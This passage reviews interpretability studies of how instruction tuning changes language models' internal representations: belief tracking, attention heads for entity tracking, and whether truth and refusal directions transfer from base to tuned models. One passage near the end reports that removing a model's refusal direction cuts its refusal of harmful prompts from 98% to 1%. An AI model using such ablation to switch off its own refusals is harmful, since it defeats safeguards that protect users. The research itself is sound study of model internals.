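The paper suggests that tuning makes the model infer beliefs more reliably and adds something to the representation of inferred beliefs that stated ones lack. A subspace found with stated beliefs would miss this addition, while one found with inferred beliefs would still include the part that both kinds share. The table compares models of different sizes, but base models in general kept at least 0.74 of the effect, so size probably doesn't explain the 0.47.

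OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed no such imbalance, so tuning doesn't always produce one. But the researchers didn't run this test on the base OLMo-2 model, so they can't show that tuning left the representation unchanged.

#### Beliefs about beliefs

Tuning made the largest difference on beliefs about beliefs (*second-order* beliefs), where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 9% to 94%. In the test, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Base models of every size up to 32 billion parameters failed. The 7B base model's 9% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours, so it was systematically giving the real colour.

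How much help the base models received made a great difference:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-14B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 11% | 37% |
| Two steps, Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it | 99% | 100% |
| Explicit walk through the reasoning | 100% | 100% |

Steele and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changes whether the model uses the ability without help. The two-step prompt doesn't state how to choose the answer, so the base model has to combine the steps itself.

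The base models' high scores show that they can report Ben's belief when the prompt leads them to it, but not that they represent one belief inside another. In this test, what Anna thinks Ben thinks is always the same as what Ben thinks, so a model that has been led to Ben's belief can answer correctly by repeating the same colour.

A text with three colours, in which one character is wrong about what another believes, gives a less ambiguous result. Given worked examples, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B used a separate router for the nested belief, and the router for ordinary beliefs had no effect on the nested one. This is evidence, though from only one model, that pretraining can produce a distinct mechanism for nested beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the nested belief used the same value slot as an ordinary one, and 90% to 100% of the effect carried over.

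Tuned models can also pass these tests with a shortcut. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on the second-order colour test, but only 57% to 65% when the researchers replaced the colours with an object that one character moves while the other is away. Its order gap was 60 to 70 points, so its answers depended mostly on position. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on the object version, with an order gap of 7 points.

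### Fine-tuning and the same attention heads

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B, the first version of Meta's model, with three fine-tuned versions, down to the level of individual attention heads. The task is *entity tracking*, in which a text puts seven objects in seven labelled boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. Random guessing among the seven objects would be correct 14% of the time.

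They first identified 72 heads in Llama-7B that account for its performance. They then tested the same 72 heads in the tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, training only a small add-on | 82% | 73% |
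| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, training all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The 72 heads performed 6 to 7 points better in the arithmetic-tuned models than in Llama-7B, which is somewhat less than half of the 16-point gain. A search for the relevant heads in the arithmetic-tuned models found 175, including most of the original 72, and the additional heads did the same jobs. So arithmetic tuning strengthened an existing mechanism and added more heads to it.

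The researchers also gave Llama-7B and a tuned model the same text and copied the outputs of some of the tuned model's heads into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name brought Llama-7B up to the tuned model's accuracy, but these outputs carry the answer itself, so copying them partly supplies the answer. Accuracy also rose when the researchers copied only the outputs of the heads that pass along the object's position, which is better evidence that tuning improved information the base model can already use.

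Vicuna is the most relevant comparison for the belief results, because it was tuned on conversations, which are closer to the training data of Llama-2's chat models than arithmetic is. Its accuracy rose by one point, within the standard error of about two points for 500 items. So tuning can strengthen a pretrained mechanism, but in this study the gain depended on the training data, and chat tuning produced no clear improvement. The boxes' contents never change and the texts have no characters, so the task tests only part of what tracking Noor's belief would need. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied one task and three tuned models, and that more work would be needed to show whether their finding is typical.

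### Directions that transfer from base to tuned models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a base model's truth direction for factual statements still works after tuning. This direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, so finding it didn't require fitting thousands of weights. The paper compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with SFT only, and Meta's fully tuned Instruct model. Each version received four labelled statements before the one it had to judge.

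The researchers built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six possible test sets:

| Activations from | Probe from the same model | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| SFT only | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The probe trained on the base model worked slightly better on the tuned models than their own probes did. It also did better on the tuned models than on the base model. On statements about which country a city is in, it scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model. Tuning had made true and false statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed, so a belief probe's accuracy could rise without a new representation.

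Du and colleagues also added or subtracted the direction to switch a model's answer between true and false. The base model's direction worked about as well in the tuned models as the tuned models' own directions, with effects differing by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. Experiments on Mistral-7B gave similar results.

Refusal behaved differently. The researchers found a direction that controls whether a model declines a harmful request. Instruct refused 98% of harmful prompts. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction from Instruct only cut it to 95%. Adding Instruct's own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% when the researchers added the base model's. Adding the base model's direction to the SFT-only model raised refusals of harmless prompts to 85%, so tuning changed the direction gradually.

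Tuning can also add representations that the base model doesn't have. When Du and colleagues copied activations for factual statements from the base model into a tuned one, the tuned model nearly always used them correctly, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. In the entity-tracking study, by contrast, Llama-7B could use activations from its tuned versions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they intervened on different tasks and parts of the network, but together they show that tuning doesn't always just strengthen what the base model already has.

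None of these tests involved a character's belief, so a protagonist direction might transfer between base and tuned models, as the truth direction did, or change, as the refusal direction did. The matching value slots in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the representation of a belief's content would transfer. To test whether the representation of whose belief it is would transfer, researchers would need to find a router in a base model and insert it into the tuned version.
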